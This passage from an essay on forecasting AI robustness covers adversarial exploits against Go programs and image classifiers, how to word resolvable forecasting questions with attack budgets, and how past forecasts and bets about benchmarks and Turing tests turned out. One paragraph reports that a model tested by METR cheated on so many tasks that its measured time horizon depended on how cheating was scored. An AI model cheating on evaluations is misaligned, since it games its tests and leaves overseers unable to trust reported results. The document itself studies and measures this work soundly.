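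Ordinary tests can also miss the bad inputs completely. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt appear in fewer than 0.1% of Go games. Even if a fault made KataGo lose all of those games, its ordinary win rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

Capability is also a weak predictor of robustness in language models. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). In AISI's experience, the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into them. Reliability is more useful for ruling out robustness than for predicting it, because an agent that fails half the time without interference is unlikely to do better under attack.

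### Features that may predict closure

With only two closed cases, almost any feature they share will look predictive. It is still worth checking the plausible ones against the table.

The best predictor of robustness so far is whether someone can calculate a system's worst case. Of the thirteen cases, only checkers and limit hold'em had a worst case that could be calculated, and only those two became robust. The comparison is partly circular, because the calculation is also the best evidence that a system is robust, but in limit hold'em it also helped guide the repairs.

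A limited set of moves is less useful for forecasting. The rules list every legal move in six of the thirteen cases (checkers, chess, Arimaa, Go and the two forms of poker). Both closed cases are among the six, but a feature assigned to six cases at random would cover both 19% of the time (15 of the 78 possible pairs). Go is a counterexample because its programs were still *open* when researchers last attacked them, despite its simple rules. Image classifiers have also been open for 13 years, even though their standard test limits what an attacker may change.

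Search during play helps if it reveals the system's mistake, as it did with the simplest traps in chess and with unfamiliar bets in no-limit hold'em. It helped much less against the ring attack in Go. To forecast how much search will help a new system, it is useful to know how far ahead the system must look before its mistake becomes obvious, and whether it would consider the right reply at all. Finished text has no equivalent of this search, because the writer gets no chance to respond to the detector.

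Continued investment seems necessary but not sufficient for robustness. All four cases in which exploits were eliminated or became harder to carry out had years of sustained work behind them, and the Dota 2, StarCraft II and no-limit poker projects ended before anyone could find out whether more work would have made those systems robust. But image classifiers remain exploitable despite having had more research than any of the games, and KataGo's developers kept training against new exploits without making it robust. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since people are more willing to keep funding work that is succeeding.

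### Writing a question that can be resolved

"Will Go programs become robust by 2030?" has no clear answer, because two people could look at the same games and disagree. A usable question names the attacker, the budget, the access, the threshold and the date. For KataGo it might ask whether, during 2027, anyone will publish an attacking program that beats the strongest official network of 1 January 2027, on these terms:

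- The attacker loses to ordinary amateurs, so that its wins come from an exploit and not from greater strength.
- Its training takes at most 3,700 GPU-days on a stated type of processor, including the training of any earlier attacker it starts from. This is about what the last successful attack took.
- It may query KataGo's network as often as it likes but may not alter it, and KataGo examines 4,096 positions per move.
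- It wins at least half of 200 or more games.
- The results appear by 31 December 2027.

Each term can change the answer. Without a limit on compute, an attack that needs a huge amount of it would count the same as one that needs little. Without a fixed number of visits, beating a version of KataGo that hardly searches could count as a success.

A forecasting question also has to define what the attacker's budget covers. FAR.AI reports dollars for an attacker who already has its software, while AISI reports hours of an expert's time, so a $1,000 limit could allow very different attacks depending on what it covers. FAR.AI plans to update its test as attacks and defences change, so a question that relies on the test should name the version.

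A forecasting question should specify in advance how to handle ambiguous or missing results. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on so many tasks that the result depended on how the cheating was scored. R&D World gives a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A question about whether Sol's horizon would exceed 24 hours could have resolved either way if it didn't specify how to score cheating. It would also need a second source or a cancellation rule, since METR has published no horizon for several recent models.

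The hardest problem in forecasting robustness is that nobody may attempt an attack. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a capable team will attack KataGo's new networks in 2027, and an 80% chance that such a team would succeed. The forecast for the question above should then be 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, which a reader could easily mistake for confidence that KataGo is robust. A conditional question avoids this ambiguity. Forecasters would estimate the chance that a team wins half its games if it reports using at least 1,000 GPU-days on an attack, and the question would be cancelled if no team does. A sponsor could also pay for the attack in advance, which would guarantee a result and add to the few observations available.

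## How have past forecasts of robustness turned out?

Few people have made forecasts of robustness that are precise enough to check. The clearest example comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best accuracy that any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under attack. The other three measured ability: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level) and Something Something v2 (recognising what happens in short videos).

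### Steinhardt's four benchmarks

The last column gives the difference in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which the forecasters overestimated progress. Their error was smaller than on MATH, but they had expected the CIFAR-10 record to rise by about four points, to 70.4%, and it rose by at most 0.7 points between the forecast and its target date, having already reached 65.9% at the end of 2020. Classifiers passed 70.4% in 2023, between six and eighteen months late. On MATH, the forecasters expected 52% by June 2025, and a system came within two points of that three years early.

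The forecasters also gave 90% probability ranges, and the MATH and MMLU results fell outside them. If the ranges had been accurate and the errors independent, two or more of the four results would fall outside only about 5% of the time. The CIFAR-10 robustness result was inside its range, near the edge, so the forecasters had allowed for an error of that size.

The contrast between robustness and ability could be luck. If exactly one of four benchmarks falls short for reasons unrelated to its subject, the chance that it is the robustness benchmark is one in four. The MATH forecasts also happened to come due on the day that a language model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If they had come due a day earlier, they would have been too optimistic as well.

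Later results suggest that the error on mathematics was not due to luck. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the 2021 forecast for June 2023 was 21%, and the result was 69.6%. Weak incentives may have contributed, since prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 to predict the MATH record in 2026, with no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

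Forecasts of ability improved after that first surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt published predictions for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, did slightly better. Other groups still underestimated progress, and Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. In a separate 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong general track records at first gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, but a system passed that level a year early. Steinhardt scored only MATH and MMLU in his 2023 review, so it is unclear whether forecasts of robustness improved too.

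By 2025, typical forecasts of AI ability were fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most median predictions in a survey were close to the results, although the median prediction for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low.

### Two Turing tests on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions that include a Turing test. The easier one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the other has the same wording without "weakly". Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the original version of the easier question, lists four conditions that a single system must meet:

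- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- It learns to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

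The harder question uses a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text. Judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to expose the machine. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces further conditions, including assembling a detailed model car with robotic hardware and averaging at least 90% on MMLU.

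The easier Turing test is adversarial too. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a blog post from May 2023, argues that it is the hardest of the four conditions because judges can aim their questions at any weak point they find. In the 2018 final, four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes per round, over four rounds. To win silver, a program had to fool at least two of the four judges. Even a perfect imitation would have only an 11/16 (69%) chance of doing so, assuming each judge guessed at random.

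The table gives the median forecasts at two dates. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| Event | Median in October 2025 | Median in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | 10 May 2029 | – |
| General AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 |

Neither general-AI question had resolved by the later date. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast then ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. The gap between the two medians had shrunk from five years and eight months to three years and two months.

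Each question resolves only when a system has met all of its conditions, so that gap may be the time that forecasters expect robots to need before they can build the model car, rather than the expected wait between a system that passes an ordinary test and one that withstands a determined judge. The middle row of the table supports this reading. It comes from a separate question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), whose median in October 2025 was 19 months after the one for weakly general AI and about four years before the one for general AI. Most of the gap therefore seemed to come from conditions other than the harder Turing test, although only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, compared with more than 1,700 for each of the others.

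A gap between two medians can also differ from the median delay. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In the first, weakly general AI arrives in 2026 and general AI in 2036. In the second, they arrive in 2027 and 2028, and in the third, both arrive in 2030. The median dates are 2027 and 2030, three years apart, but the median delay is one year. When Metaculus asked how long after the silver Turing test an AGI system would appear, the median answer was 1.33 years, though only 41 people had answered, and they may have had a different definition of AGI in mind.

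Even a pass on the harder test would be limited evidence of robustness. One successful demonstration meets the condition, so the judges get no second session to use what they learned in the first. MaNa and Dota 2 players needed repeated games to find and refine their exploits.

On the easier question, the early forecasts now look far too cautious, and a later one was too optimistic. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and then January 2026, which passed without a resolution. Requirements other than the Turing test may have kept the question from resolving. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader on the prediction market Manifold bet on no because of the game Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single unified system.

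### Kurzweil against Kapor

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a $20,000 bet on whether a computer will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) explains the rules and maintains that one will. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) quotes Kapor's prediction: "By 2029 no computer — or machine intelligence — will have passed the Turing test."

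Ray Kurzweil has bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. When Eugene Goostman's makers announced a pass in 2014, Kurzweil rejected it, although accepting it would have helped his side. He expected a long period of dubious claims. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can settle it. Jones and Bergen's finding that judges couldn't pick out GPT-5 after 15 minutes therefore doesn't settle the bet.

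Forecasters disagree about who will win. In October 2025, the Metaculus crowd gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. A month later, two markets listed on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* put the same event at 52% and 55%. Manifold's traders use play money, which may make their prices less reliable. Some of the difference could also come from doubts that the foundation will test a suitable model in time, since even a capable model can't win the bet without a test.

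### Alexander's bet on image models

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet that a published set of failures by OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would disappear. DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a description but often got the relationships between them wrong. Alexander expected such problems to go away "with a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor thought that truly solving them would take something close to full human-level AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*.

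According to Surge AI, a data-labelling company that judged some of the attempts, Alexander would win the bet if a model produced at least one correct picture for three of five prompts by 1 June 2025, with ten tries at each prompt. The prompts included a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms and a llama with a bell on its tail.

In September 2022, Alexander claimed that pictures from Google's Imagen had won his bet on compositionality in image models, but an independent evaluation found that they fell short. That December, Metaculus opened the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), and its forecasters put the chance of a win at 90%. The question resolved No. Chen, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported that DALL-E 3 drew the cat in a top hat correctly nine times out of ten but failed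 with the bell, the lipstick and a key in a raven's mouth. Alexander (2025) reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that ChatGPT-4o met the terms in 2025.

He was right about the deadline but far too optimistic about "a few months". The forecasters who gave 90% were also too optimistic, and they were forecasting an ordinary ability. Their error is an exception to the idea that people always underestimate what AI will be able to do.

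The bet doesn't measure robustness, because the prompts were fixed and repeated tries helped the model instead of an attacker. A model that drew each picture correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success in ten tries, and would win the bet, by getting three or more of the five prompts, about 77% of the time. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had strong grounds to claim the bet, but denied that image models had mastered how parts combine into a whole. He had made a similar objection about language models in 2022.

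### Too optimistic about robustness, too cautious about ability?

Only the CIFAR-10 forecast for June 2022 allows a direct comparison between a numerical prediction of robustness and a published result. It was too optimistic, but one overshoot is weak evidence of bias because an unbiased forecaster would overshoot half the time. Five in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The general-AI questions don't yet add evidence because they combine robustness with other conditions and are still open. The Kurzweil-Kapor bet is also still open.

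The evidence that forecasters were too cautious about ability is stronger, at least for 2021 and early 2022, when they underestimated progress on two benchmarks by more than their stated ranges allowed. It has since weakened, because the 2025 forecasts were mostly close and the 90% forecast for image models was too optimistic. Forecasters today therefore have little reason to routinely correct for excessive caution about ability. For robustness, the CIFAR-10 result justifies at most a small adjustment towards slower progress.

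Even when results are public, the verdict on a forecast can depend on which results count. A commenter on *AI forecasting two years in* pointed out that the MATH record had risen to 84.3% if one counted GPT-4 with code execution. Another replied that the rules had excluded calculators since early 2022. The same forecast could look far too low if the GPT-4 result counted, or about right if it didn't.

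Forecasts about Turing tests are harder to resolve because the organisers can stop holding the tests. Five people gave a median forecast of July 2031 on Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, but the question resolved as ambiguous, presumably because the contest had ended. On Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 people gave a combined forecast of 60%, and in December 2024 the question was closed but not yet resolved. Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* have argued over whether results from five-minute conversations should count towards a two-hour test.

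The Arimaa prize avoided most of these problems, because Syed set its terms in advance and kept holding the contest until a program won.
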